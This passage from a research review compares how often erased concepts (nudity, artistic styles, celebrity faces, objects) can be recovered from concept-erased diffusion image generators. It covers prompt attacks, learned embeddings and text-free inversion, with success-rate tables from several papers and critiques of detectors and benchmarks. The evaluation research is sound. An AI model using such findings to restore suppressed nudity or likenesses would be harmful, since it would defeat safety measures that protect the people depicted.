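The choice of detector is a stronger reason than the choice of attacks to doubt that nudity is the most recoverable concept. Yin and colleagues scored nudity with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 and counted any body part it detected. In the VisualErase audit, AdvUnlearn had a similar rate at the same threshold, but the rate fell to 0.7% under the anatomy check. That check is strict and also rejected most of the original model's images, but even allowing for this, nudity would be about as well erased as the church. Nobody has applied an equally strict check to the objects, so nudity, styles and objects may all return very rarely on the best hardened models when the attacker is limited to text. Fitted embeddings and inversion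 still recover a good deal from some of these models.

### AEGIS and the opposite ranking

In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found a different order. Their method, also called AEGIS, tries to locate the centre of a family of related meanings, such as those of "naked" and "erotic", and pushes the model away from that centre rather than from a single name. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against AEGIS on 8% of prompts for nudity, 12% for Van Gogh and 6% for the church. P4D succeeded on 12%, 36% and 28%, and Ring-A-Bell on 4%, 10% and 8%. Van Gogh was the most recoverable of the three concepts under every attack, and nudity was the least recoverable under P4D and Ring-A-Bell.

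AEGIS, an eraser designed to cover synonyms, had a lower UnlearnDiffAtk rate than ESD in the same tables for both nudity (8% versus 73%) and the church (6% versus 60%). Because churches have few synonyms, these results only partly fit the idea that such an eraser might help most with concepts that have many.

Nudity also stays erased relatively well under methods other than AEGIS. With STEREO, which hardens a model against fitted embeddings, nudity returned on 14% of prompts in these tests, Van Gogh's style on 30% and the church on 28%. With SalUn, nudity returned on 11% and the church on 62%.

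SalUn's low figure for nudity came with a large loss of image quality. Erasing nudity raised its FID from the original model's 16.7 to 33.6, while erasing the church raised it only to 17.4. SalUn evidently damaged the model much more when erasing nudity, and a badly damaged model resists attacks because it has trouble drawing anything. That explanation doesn't work for STEREO, whose FID was lower for nudity than for the style or the church.

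The results for STEREO, where the attack succeeds twice as often on style as on nudity, also conflict with those of Yin and colleagues, who report 31% for nudity and 0% for Van Gogh under the same attack. A looser classifier is unlikely to be the reason, because UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates on Van Gogh in the AEGIS paper are within five points of the top-1 rates from 2023 for ESD, Forget-Me-Not, Ablating Concepts and UCE.

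Some of the Van Gogh figures in the AEGIS paper need checking. Under both P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk, Receler has the same rates as ESD, RECE the same as Forget-Me-Not, and AGE the same as Ablating Concepts. Three matches under both attacks are unlikely to be a coincidence. The UnlearnDiffAtk rates for ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts are close to those from 2023, so any copying error is more likely to be in the figures for Receler, RECE and AGE. However, the P4D rates for ESD, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts are 22 to 32 points above the top-1 rates from 2023. The matches don't involve the figures for AEGIS itself.

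Recoverability can depend heavily on which part of the model a method changes, as the results for AdvUnlearn show. To make the comparison fair, Li and colleagues used versions of every method that alter the denoiser. This version of AdvUnlearn let nudity through on 65% of prompts, Van Gogh on 38% and the church on 58%. Yin and colleagues report 21%, 2% and 6% for AdvUnlearn, whose recommended version retrains the text encoder. The papers may differ in other ways, but the 52-point difference for the church is about twice the largest gap between concept types within either set of figures.

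### Newer base models

Li and colleagues repeated the AEGIS tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a different text encoder and whose makers filtered its training images to remove sexual content. The table gives UnlearnDiffAtk's success rates on both versions, with AdvUnlearn applied to the denoiser.

| Erasure method | Nudity, 1.4 | Van Gogh, 1.4 | Church, 1.4 | Nudity, 2.1 | Van Gogh, 2.1 | Church, 2.1 |
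|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 73 | 36 | 60 | 74 | 52 | 76 |
| AdvUnlearn | 65 | 38 | 58 | 58 | 48 | 44 |
| AEGIS | 8 | 12 | 6 | 27 | 28 | 16 |

Nudity had the highest rate for only four of the eight methods tested on version 2.1, compared with six of the same eight on version 1.4, although three of those six are the methods with suspect Van Gogh figures. The change is consistent with the filtering, which made nudity rarer in the training data but left churches and paintings alone. However, AEGIS became three times worse at suppressing nudity on the filtered model, an unexpected result if filtering were the only cause. Li and colleagues suggest that version 2.1 stores its concepts in a more entangled form, but these success rates can't test that guess.

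Zhang and colleagues had earlier reused nudity prompts optimised against ESD on version 1.4 to attack Forget-Me-Not on three versions of the generator. The prompts succeeded 82% of the time on 1.4, 39% on 2.0 and 49% on 2.1. The lower rates on 2.0 and 2.1 also look like an effect of filtering, but a prompt tuned to one text encoder would probably work less well on another whatever the concept. Reusing Van Gogh or church prompts in the same way would have separated the two explanations.

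Yin and colleagues report plain-prompt results for nudity on Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor. The unmodified model produced nudity on 11.3% of 4,703 I2P prompts, compared with 10.3% for ESD and 5.4% for S-GRACE. The starting rate is so low that these results are weak evidence of how recoverable nudity is.

Stable Diffusion 3 has a different architecture, a transformer trained with flow matching to turn noise into images. Li and colleagues tested eleven existing methods on it, along with their own, CeFlune, which finds the parts of a model that respond to a concept and retrains only those. For each of six concepts, they used 200 prompts that had each produced the concept five times out of five on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They report how often each method removed the concept when no attack was used. The table converts these figures to the percentage of images in which the concept remained.

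| Model | Nudity | Van Gogh | Church | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.5 | 67.5 | 66.5 | 87.5 | 52.5 | 90.0 |
| ESD | 15.0 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| SLD (strongest setting) | 27.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CeFlune | 9.0 | 1.0 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| EraseAnything | 17.5 | 2.0 | 11.5 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 75.0 |
| CASteer | 1.5 | 20.0 | 55.0 | 66.5 | 24.0 | 93.0 |

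Nudity survives ESD, SLD and CeFlune more often than the other concepts do, and the gap widens after adjusting for the original model's lower rate for nudity. The pattern reverses with EraseAnything and CASteer, which barely erase garbage trucks. Both methods were developed for other generators, so their failures on objects may come from the transfer to Stable Diffusion 3. ESD scored perfectly on Van Gogh because the erased model had largely stopped following prompts. Its CLIPScore, which measures how well images fit their captions, fell from 25.4 to 14.5 on ordinary captions.

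The detection criteria make high rates more likely for nudity and Van Gogh. Li and colleagues count feet, bellies and armpits as nudity, and they accept Van Gogh's style if it is among the classifier's top ten predictions. More importantly, these rates were measured before any attack, so they show only which concepts the erasure methods failed to remove. It is still unknown whether an optimised prompt would recover nudity more often than a parachute on Stable Diffusion 3.

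Their main comparison of attacks uses version 1.4 and averages the success rates over the six concepts, which hides any difference between types. But it shows how much results can vary between laboratories. P4D averaged 6.9% against ESD, whereas the 2023 figures for the same six concepts average 42%. Images made with P4D's prompts had a CLIPScore of only 11.2 against the original prompts, less than half the score for UnlearnDiffAtk. The attack had probably degenerated into strings that produced unrelated images, in which case its low success rate did not reflect any resistance by ESD. UnlearnDiffAtk averaged 58% against ESD, closer to the 47% from 2023.

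### The missing faces

None of these comparisons includes a prompt attack on an erased celebrity. Li and colleagues show pictures of celebrities generated by Stable Diffusion 3 before and after erasure with CeFlune, but the prompts were ordinary ones, and a few selected pictures can't establish how often the erasure works.

CPE adds small gates to the attention layers so that erasure affects the chosen concept and little else. Erasing a face requires that precision, so CPE is an obvious candidate for a test on celebrities. Yin and colleagues attacked it on nudity and Van Gogh. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded on 30% of nudity prompts and 12% of Van Gogh prompts, and P4D on 37% and 10%. Before the attacks, the rates were 3.5% and 0%, so the attacks caused nearly all of the failures. It would be rash to predict the rate for faces from these results.

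The nearest evidence is the VisualErase team's test on Taylor Swift, in which three prompt attacks never brought back her likeness, by the team's own judgement. The test covered one celebrity and one unusually robust method, so it can't establish whether identities as a type are safer than nudity, but it suggests that typed prompts don't always bring back an erased face.

### The bias towards nudity

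Researchers know more about the recoverability of nudity because they attack it more than other concepts. Yin and colleagues compare S-GRACE with seven other erasure methods on nudity and Van Gogh, three on violence, and two on illegal activity and Picasso. The comparisons include CPE and STEREO for nudity and Van Gogh but not for any object. In all this work, the style tested is mostly Van Gogh's, which is unusually easy to recognise, and the objects are a few Imagenette classes.

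The supplementary experiments are narrower still. Zhang and colleagues used nudity when they varied the position and length of the added text, and when they moved prompts between models. Yin and colleagues also used nudity to test which parts of S-GRACE matter and whether its text encoder protects other generators. In the encoder test, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate was 13% on the model for which they had trained the encoder, and 23% to 44% on three related models. It is unknown whether protection against recovering an erased church concept would transfer any better.

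Some attacks also suit certain concepts better than others. Yin and colleagues could not run Ring-A-Bell on illegal activity because its inventors had not given enough detail to reproduce it for that concept. They also use different settings of the attack for harmful content, styles and objects. If an attack's settings are well tested for nudity but improvised for fish, the erasure of fish will look more robust than it is.

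The bias can also make nudity harder to recover than other concepts, because defenders tune their methods on it. In S-GRACE, the weight on one term controls how closely the adversarial inputs must keep to the target's meaning. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity on 13% of prompts at the chosen weight, 37% at five times that weight, and 74% with the term removed. Yin and colleagues used the weight that worked for nudity on every other concept. Li and colleagues likewise tested the components of AEGIS on nudity, which may be one reason AEGIS suppresses nudity better than Van Gogh's style.

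Trying more attacks on a concept also raises the highest success rate recorded for it. If people try ten attacks on nudity and two on the tench, the highest rate for nudity will probably be higher even if the two concepts are equally recoverable. Small prompt sets can easily hide a real difference between a style and an object, since a measured rate of 50% is uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction with 142 prompts and by about 14 with 50.

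## Experiments with learned embeddings and text-free inversion

In 2023, Pham and colleagues attacked all four concept types with one technique, Concept Inversion, which puts a learned embedding in the prompt where the target's name would normally go. Averaged over the seven erasure methods they tested, the share of images in which ResNet-50 recognised the erased object rose from 9.9% to 57.9%. For Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, they report a rise from 8.2% to 67.1%, although the averages in their table give 65.6% for the second figure. Participants' ratings of how well an image matched an artist's style rose from 1.31 to 3.7 out of 5. The average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171, compared with 100 for the original model.

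### Objects and faces after normalisation

The raw recovery rate is eight or nine percentage points higher for faces than for objects, but the original model also scores higher on faces (90.9%, against 77.9% for objects). Normalised recovery is nearly the same for both, at $(57.9-9.9)/(77.9-9.9) = 0.71$ for objects and $(65.6-8.2)/(90.9-8.2) = 0.69$ for faces, or 0.71 with the stated figure of 67.1%.

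The agreement is partly a result of averaging, as the normalised figures for each method show. Two of the methods appear here for the first time. Selective Amnesia fine-tunes the model to generate substitute images when prompted with the erased name, while keeping the weights that matter most for other concepts close to their old values. Negative prompting changes only the sampler, steering it away from the unwanted concept at every step.

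| Erasure method | Objects | Identities |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| UCE | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Negative prompting | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| SLD (medium setting) | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Objects are more recoverable under five methods, and faces are clearly more recoverable under Ablating Concepts and Selective Amnesia. Those two methods overwrite the target with something else, and Pham and colleagues replaced objects with kangaroos, and celebrities with middle-aged people or clowns. A model that has learned to draw an ordinary middle-aged man instead of Brad Pitt still has to draw a man's face. It may therefore keep more of what it needs to draw Pitt than a model that has learned to draw a kangaroo instead of a church keeps of what it needs to draw the church.

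ESD and UCE allow a cleaner comparison because Pham and colleagues used each method to erase faces and objects in much the same way. The results for both methods favour objects by 0.10 or less. This evidence is weak because it covers only two celebrities and the researchers fitted the face embeddings for five times as long as the others.

Participants rated the recovered images above those of the unmodified model, so style recovery would exceed 1, although the ratings can't be normalised exactly. The embedding was learned from real works by the artist, like those that participants used for comparison, whereas the original model was prompted only with the artist's name. Some of the high rating probably reflects what the embedding learned from those works rather than what the erased model had kept.

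The normalised recovery of about 2 for nudity is based on a count of exposed body parts. One image can add several to that count, so the result can exceed 100%, unlike a share of images. The original model's figure of 100 must be an average, perhaps over the different body-part labels, because NudeNet detected exposed parts in 382 of that model's images. The researchers also fitted the embedding to those 382 images, which NudeNet had selected for their nudity, so it pushed every prompt strongly towards nudity. Comparing the result with the 0.7 for objects and faces therefore doesn't show that nudity is three times as recoverable.

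### Differences among objects

Recovery varies far more among the ten Imagenette classes than between objects and faces. The table gives normalised recovery under four methods for nine of the classes, leaving out the cassette player because its original rate is very low.

| Object | ESD | UCE | Forget-Me-Not | Ablating Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Parachute | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
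| Gas pump | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 0.41 |
| Chain saw | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| French horn | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Tench | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Garbage truck | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| English springer | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.35 |
| Golf ball | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Under ESD alone, recovery ranges from 0.30 for the golf ball to 1.10 for the church. Objects can therefore appear much safer or much less safe than faces, depending on which object is tested.

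Only the parachute behaves consistently across the four methods. How easily an object can be recovered seems to depend on how a particular method erased it, rather than on the object alone. Under ESD, the church, parachute, tench and garbage truck rank in the same order as they did with optimised prompts in the 2023 experiment by Zhang and colleagues, but under UCE the garbage truck ranks first of the four and the tench far behind.

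The three zeros under Forget-Me-Not need a different explanation. Pham and colleagues had no published settings for that method, so they tuned it themselves until the erasure seemed to work. Their model generated no churches from ordinary prompts, whereas the Forget-Me-Not model that Zhang and colleagues attacked still generated them for 52%. Pham and colleagues also report that the few models from which they could not recover a concept tended to generate poor images in general, although the examples they print are of Van Gogh. Their Forget-Me-Not model may have resisted the attack on churches because the tuning had damaged it.

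### Van Gogh, Taylor Swift and nudity under three kinds of attack

In *VisualErase* (2026), Xiang and colleagues repeated Concept Inversion alongside five prompt attacks and TINA+, their text-free inversion test. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the target appeared, based on their anatomy check for nudity. They did not test AdvUnlearn on Taylor Swift.

| Target and test | Original | ESD | AdvUnlearn | STEREO | VisualErase |
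|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, no attack | 76 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Van Gogh, UnlearnDiffAtk | 96 | 32 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Van Gogh, learned embedding | 60 | 8 | 44 | 4 | 0 |
| Van Gogh, TINA+ | 76 | 60 | 68 | 46 | 0 |
| Swift, no attack | 100 | 38 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Swift, UnlearnDiffAtk | 100 | 98 | – | 0 | 8 |
| Swift, learned embedding | 84 | 76 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Swift, TINA+ | 100 | 96 | – | 94 | 6 |
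| Nudity, no attack | 35.6 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nudity, UnlearnDiffAtk | 39.8 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nudity, learned embedding | 3.5 | 46.5 | 49.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Nudity, TINA+ | 42.4 | 39.0 | 44.9 | 47.5 | 0.0 |

A single test of AdvUnlearn can be misleading. Optimised prompts brought back Van Gogh's style in 2% of cases, a learned embedding in 44% and text-free inversion in 68%. The last figure is close to the original model's 76%, as expected, because AdvUnlearn leaves the denoiser unchanged. The 44% is more informative because a learned embedding still passes through the text encoder, which AdvUnlearn retrained. The adversarial training evidently protected against the typed prompts it searched over but not against other inputs.

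On Van Gogh's style, ESD is far more vulnerable than AdvUnlearn to optimised prompts (32% compared with 2%) but far less vulnerable to learned embeddings (8% compared with 44%). Which method erases the style better therefore depends on the attack.

The 8% result is also hard to reconcile with the 2023 study, in which participants rated recovered styles above the original model's images. A strict style classifier can't fully explain the difference, since it accepted 60% of the images when Xiang and colleagues ran the attack on the original model. The two teams may have fitted their embeddings to different pictures or attacked different versions of ESD.

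The learned-embedding results for nudity cannot be normalised against the original model, because the attack worked poorly on that model. It produced recognisable anatomy in 3.5% of cases, whereas the model does so on 35.6% of the same kind of prompts with no attack, so the fitted embedding evidently interfered. The attack did much better against ESD (46.5%) and AdvUnlearn (49.3%). This difference more likely reflects large variation in the quality of the fit from model to model than erasure making nudity more than ten times easier to produce. A low rate under this attack is therefore poor evidence that a concept has gone.

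Tests on Taylor Swift's likeness include the prompt attacks on an erased face that earlier comparisons lacked. Against ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 98% of cases. ESD had erased her poorly, leaving her in 38% of images from ordinary prompts, but normalised recovery is still 0.97. Against STEREO, all five prompt attacks and the learned embedding failed every time. A face can therefore be either the easiest or the hardest target to recover with a typed prompt, depending on the erasure method.

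STEREO was trained to resist learned embeddings, and it does so for all three targets. Text-free inversion bypasses it for all three, at a rate slightly above the original model's for nudity and 94% for Swift.

VisualErase has by far the best results. Its highest rates across the seven attacks are 0% for Van Gogh, 8% for Taylor Swift and 0.1% for nudity. However, the authors tested their own method, on one painter and one celebrity, with a nudity check they wrote themselves. All seven attacks are older than the method, and an attacker who knew how VisualErase works might do better. Nobody has yet published such an attempt.

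VisualErase trains two of the denoiser's predictions, one made with a prompt and one made without. Ablation experiments on Van Gogh show that its resistance comes mainly from training the prediction without a prompt. TINA+ still recovered the style in 66% of cases when Xiang and colleagues trained only the prediction with a prompt, but in only 2% when they trained only the one without. Training only the prediction without a prompt also reduced general image quality until they added a term to protect it.

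Attack success also depended on which layers were retrained. When only the key and value matrices of cross-attention were retrained, the ones that UCE rewrites, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 2% of cases and TINA+ in 46%. When only self-attention was retrained, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded in 6% and TINA+ in 0%. This fits the earlier evidence that the ability to generate a concept lies partly outside cross-attention.

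### Text-free inversion on nine targets

In the paper that introduced TINA+, Xiang and colleagues covered more targets, including four objects and three celebrities. They tested twelve erasure methods, each on the concepts it was meant to erase. The table compares UnlearnDiffAtk with TINA+ on ESD and STEREO, again as percentages of cases, but here NudeNet scores nudity.

| Target | ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk | ESD, TINA+ | STEREO, UnlearnDiffAtk | STEREO, TINA+ |
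|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 76 | 86 | 25 | 97 |
| Van Gogh | 32 | 60 | 0 | 46 |
| Church | 66 | 90 | 10 | 78 |
| Parachute | 58 | 84 | 6 | 80 |
| Garbage truck | 32 | 74 | 6 | 66 |
| Tench | 46 | 64 | 2 | 66 |
| Taylor Swift | 98 | 96 | 0 | 94 |
| Elon Musk | 100 | 98 | 0 | 46 |
| Adam Lambert | 92 | 94 | 0 | 64 |

With optimised prompts against ESD, all three faces are more recoverable than nudity, and Van Gogh's style and the garbage truck are the least recoverable. The high rate for Swift is therefore not unique to her. STEREO removes nearly all of these differences, at least for prompts. The exception is nudity, at 25%, which the anatomy check reduces to zero. The zero for Van Gogh matches the figure Yin and colleagues report for STEREO, but not the 30% in the AEGIS paper.

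Inversion narrows the differences under ESD, where every target scores at least 60%. Van Gogh scores lowest, partly because his ceiling is lower. TINA+ starts from pictures that the original model generated, and the style classifier recognises Van Gogh in only 76% of those. For the celebrities, the researchers kept only pictures in which the face detector had found the right person, so the ceiling is 100%. As a fraction of each target's ceiling, ESD's scores are 0.78 for Van Gogh, 0.94 for Swift and, with the anatomy check, 0.91 for nudity. STEREO's are 0.61, 0.94 and 1.12 respectively. Van Gogh remains the least recoverable of the three, though by a smaller margin than in the raw scores. Xiang and colleagues do not give the original model's rate for the objects, so this comparison excludes them.

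Swift's result can't be assumed to be typical of celebrities. Under STEREO, inversion recovered her in 94% of cases, Lambert in 64% and Musk in 46%. This 48-point spread within one concept type is nearly as wide as the spread across the whole STEREO column, and with 50 pictures of each person, it is too large to be due to chance.

AdvUnlearn again looks strong against prompts and weak against inversion. The prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the four objects in 2% to 16% of cases, while the inversion attack TINA+ recovered them in 80% to 92%. Success rates for learned embeddings fall between those of prompt attacks and inversion for some targets but not for others. Xiang and colleagues used learned embeddings to recover the tench in 40% of cases from ESD and in 2% from STEREO. The embedding attack on ESD recovered Swift in 76% of cases and Van Gogh in 8%. Pham and colleagues, however,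 had found faces and the tench about equally recoverable from ESD, at roughly 60% each.

Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, a newer image generator built on a transformer. Ordinary prompts then produced no parachutes, but TINA+ brought them back in 42 of 50 cases. Nobody has run the equivalent test on PixArt for a face, a style or nudity.

### M-ErasureBench and the ceiling effect

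Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, tested only objects, but they measured how much recovery depends on the attacker's access. They erased ten everyday classes, such as bird, ship and automobile, with ESD, UCE and Receler. They then fitted embeddings and inverted pictures using either the erased model itself or the original model as a stand-in. GroundingDINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, found the target in 96% of the original model's images. The table gives its average detection rates for the erased models.

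| Test | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26 | 18 | 15 |
| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 67 | 37 | 15 |
| Embedding fitted to the erased model | 91 | 90 | 56 |
| Embedding fitted to the original model | 41 | 36 | 12 |
| Inversion through the erased model, no prompt | 93 | 95 | 94 |
| Inversion through the original model, no prompt | 57 | 95 | 79 |

Receler's adversarial training protected completely against Ring-A-Bell, partially against fitted embeddings and not at all against inversion. Attackers who could not fit an embedding to the erased model itself did much worse against all three methods.

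The prompt used with an inverted picture also affects recovery. When Weng and colleagues named the target during inversion and sampling, ESD's rate fell from 93% to 57% and Receler's from 94% to 60%, while UCE's barely changed. The target's name evidently triggers suppression in ESD and Receler, which is why their rates are so much higher in a text-free test.

Their results by class show the same pattern as the Imagenette data. Before any attack, models erased with Receler generated birds on 3% of ordinary prompts and dogs on 2%. Embeddings fitted to the erased models then produced birds in 18% of images and dogs in 92%. Neither the concept type nor the pre-attack rate would have predicted this difference.

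Automobiles were the hardest class to suppress under ordinary prompts, still appearing on 59% of them with ESD, 44% with UCE and 51% with Receler. Weng and colleagues suggest that the concept is hard to cover because cars come in so many forms, which would make this an effect of concept breadth within a single type. Trucks are varied too, but they appeared on only 15% to 28% of prompts. GroundingDINO may also count vans or trucks as automobiles. Checking the images by hand would have shown how much of the automobile's higher rate is due to the detector.

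When Weng and colleagues inverted images through the erased model without a prompt, every class, including automobile, scored between 87% and 100% under every method. Because nearly every concept passed, this test can't show which concepts are more recoverable. It may also have been too easy to pass for a reason unrelated to erasure.

### Recovering a concept or supplying it

A learned embedding is fitted to pictures of the target, so part of the output may come from those pictures and not from the erased model. In control experiments by Pham and colleagues, however, fitting worked much worse for concepts that the model had not learned.

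Evidence on transfer between models also supports the reply. Weng and colleagues found that an embedding fitted to the original model worked less than half as often on an erased model as one fitted directly to the erased model. If the vector carried the concept by itself, it should work about equally well in either case. It seems instead to provide a route to something inside the particular model. Pham and colleagues found that vectors fitted to models with Van Gogh erased also produced his style in the original model, so the route probably leads to the same thing in both.

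STEREO's low scores also suggest that a fitted embedding can't force a concept into every model that generates images well. STEREO still generates good images in general, but embeddings recovered Van Gogh from it in only 4% of cases and Swift in none. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because STEREO's training included fitted embeddings and it may have learned to ignore them.

The objection probably has more force for some concept types than for others. A model that can no longer draw Brad Pitt can still draw faces, and a vector might recreate his likeness by combining features that the model uses for everyone. A vector might also build Van Gogh's style from thick paint, swirls and yellow. The model has fewer similar concepts from which to build a French horn. Fitted embeddings may therefore exaggerate how recoverable faces and styles are compared with objects. The controls, which used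 film characters and handwritten digits, did not test for that.

The problem is more serious for text-free inversion, because the starting noise contains as many numbers as the compressed picture it comes from and so has room for the whole picture, whereas a learned embedding is one short vector. Xiang and colleagues tested this by running inversion on an untrained denoiser with random weights. Standard inversion, the kind used in *M-ErasureBench*, still recovered a recognisable Taylor Swift in 86% of cases and Van Gogh's style in 48%. The first version of their own test, TINA, did so in 88% and 60%. On Van Gogh, the untrained network scored as high under TINA as ESD's model does under TINA+.

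They traced the false recoveries to the size of the latent. If $z_0$ is the picture's latent and has $D$ entries, then after $t$ steps of added noise its squared length should average

$$m_t = \bar{\alpha}_t \lVert z_0 \rVert^2 + (1-\bar{\alpha}_t)\,D$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as noise replaces the picture. Clean latents are usually shorter than pure noise, so the length should grow along the way. In the untrained network it shrank. The supposed starting noise was not normal noise at all, and presumably still held the picture in some disguised form. TINA+ penalises any path whose squared length drops far below $m_t$, and begins from a partly noised picture to avoid the unstable first steps. With both changes, the untrained network scored 0% for Swift and for Van Gogh.

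This correction makes TINA+ much more credible than TINA. It also casts doubt on the inversion results in *M-ErasureBench*, which had no such control. Weng and colleagues themselves note that an inverted latent inherently preserves information about the concept.

An untrained network is easy to rule out, though, because it can't draw anything. A trained model that draws well and lacks only the target is harder to rule out. Xiang and colleagues found that the penalty stays inactive on the original Stable Diffusion, because the paths already look normal. The penalty can therefore separate a trained denoiser from an untrained one, but it has not been shown to separate a model that has learned Taylor Swift's face from one that has only learned to draw faces in general. People use inversion to edit their own photographs, most of which show people and places absent from the model's training data.

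Xiang and colleagues offer further evidence that the erased models contribute something. When they fed the starting noises for four erased objects into ESD's models, the noises barely grouped by object, but the activity inside the denoiser formed four clear clusters. But the denoiser would also produce such clusters if it were just processing four different kinds of picture. The low scores for VisualErase are better evidence, because they show that a model can draw well and still fail to rebuild the target. However, VisualErase learned to redirect pictures of that target when there is no prompt, so its failure doesn't establish what success means in a model without such training.

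A photograph of an unknown woman would make a better control. If STEREO's model rebuilt her face as faithfully as Swift's, the 94% would not be evidence that Swift's likeness had survived the erasure.

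## Benchmarks covering many concepts with ordinary and indirect prompts

The attack experiments use very few targets of each type, but three benchmarks cover many more. Six-CD, by Ren and colleagues, includes ten objects, ten styles and 94 celebrities. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), by Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), covers ten celebrities, ten painters, ten fictional characters and three kinds of unsafe content. *EMMA*, by Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), covers 206 targets: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artistic styles, 30 company logos and seven kinds of unsafe content.

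Nearly all the prompts in these benchmarks are ordinary, unoptimised sentences, so most of the results are pre-attack rates. These can be a poor guide to how well an erasure holds under attack. On prompts that name a celebrity, ESD reduced the rate at which the celebrity appeared to between 2% and 14% of the original model's, depending on the benchmark. Yet UnlearnDiffAtk recovered three celebrities from ESD's models in 92% to 100% of cases.

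### General and specific concepts in Six-CD

Ren and colleagues tested ten erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They randomly picked five celebrities, five objects and five styles, and edited a separate model for each. They used the same variant of ESD for nudity, faces and objects, which removes one of the usual obstacles to comparing these categories.

The table gives the percentage of the original model's detection rate that remained after erasure. The original rates were 77% for harm (violence, hate, suicide and similar content), 81% for nudity, 94% for celebrities and 93% for objects. MACE edits the cross-attention layers and trains small add-on modules. SDD is another fine-tuning method.

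| Erasure method | Harm | Nudity | Celebrities | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 66 | 15 | 2 | 9 |
| UCE | 70 | 13 | 0 | 11 |
| MACE | 35 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| SDD | 26 | 5 | 27 | 19 |
| SLD | 41 | 51 | 0 | 9 |
| Negative prompting | 59 | 26 | 26 | 48 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 94 | 99 | 32 | 75 |

Harm persisted more than objects did under nine of the ten methods, which supports Ren and colleagues' conclusion that general concepts are harder to remove than specific ones. The evidence is much less clear for nudity, which persisted more than objects did under six methods and less under four. ESD, UCE and MACE left between 35% and 70% of the harmful images but only 5% to 15% of the nude ones, which is close to their results for objects. Celebrities were easier to remove than objects under nine of the ten methods.

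Styles can't be placed in this order. Ren and colleagues used CLIP to measure how similar each image was to the name of the style. The score was 0.31 in the original model and between 0.22 and 0.31 after erasure. Nobody knows what score an image with no trace of the style would get, so we can't tell how much of the style was removed.

In Six-CD, Ren and colleagues generated several images from each prompt with the unmodified model and measured how often the unsafe content appeared. Most I2P prompts seldom produced it, especially those meant to elicit nudity. According to the I2P dataset's own figures, cited by Moon and colleagues, NudeNet assigns a nudity probability above 50% to only 2.8% of the images generated from its prompts. Raw rates on I2P therefore make nudity look easier to erase than a celebrity's face.

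To correct for this, Ren and colleagues selected the 1,539 nudity prompts and 991 harm prompts that had worked at least four times out of five, and compared the results with those for the full sets. One of their tables labels its figures as the percentage of unwanted content that each method removed, but they must be the percentage that remained. The table gives 16.0% for ESD on the selected nudity prompts, and the detection rates before and after erasure show that ESD left 15% of the nudity. The figures for most other methods also match the share remaining. SLD is the exception, at 16% in one table and 51% in the other, so its high figure for nudity above may be a mistake. Even at 16%, nudity would have survived SLD more often than objects or faces.

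Weak prompts badly distort raw nudity rates, but dividing by the original model's rate removes most of the distortion. Measured this way, ESD left 17.9% of the nudity on the full set and 16.0% on the strong prompts, and UCE left 14.9% and 12.3%. Across the methods, the two sets of figures have a correlation of 0.98.

Ren and colleagues also ran five methods on Stable Diffusion 3. Celebrities were again easier to remove than nudity under all five, but objects were harder to remove than nudity under SLD and negative prompting. These comparisons are tentative because every rate for celebrities, characters and objects after erasure is a multiple of 1/28, so each probably comes from only 28 images. ESD left the fictional characters in every image, which fits the earlier finding that it doesn't transfer to this model.

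### Ten celebrities and ten painters in HUB

Moon and colleagues wanted prompts closer to what people type. For each target, they had a language model list attributes, such as clothing, setting and pose, and then generate about 10,000 prompts, each combining up to three attributes. They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They left out objects because they argued that nobody would realistically need to erase something as general as a car.

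The table again gives the percentage of the original model's rate that remained. The original model's rates averaged 63% for celebrities and 64% for styles, and its rate for nudity was 52%.

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Styles | Van Gogh | Andy Warhol | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD | 2 | 33 | 16 | 71 | 44 |
| Ablating Concepts | 4 | 65 | 44 | 83 | 53 |
| ESD | 14 | 15 | 4 | 49 | 43 |
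| UCE | 0 | 57 | 36 | 84 | 100 |
| Selective Amnesia | 0 | 31 | 26 | 58 | 58 |
| Receler | 1 | 6 | 2 | 26 | 32 |
| MACE | 0 | 31 | 22 | 57 | 77 |

Celebrities were the easiest of the three types to remove under every method, and nudity was the hardest under all but Ablating Concepts. This order is much clearer than Six-CD's, but three features of the test bias the results toward it.

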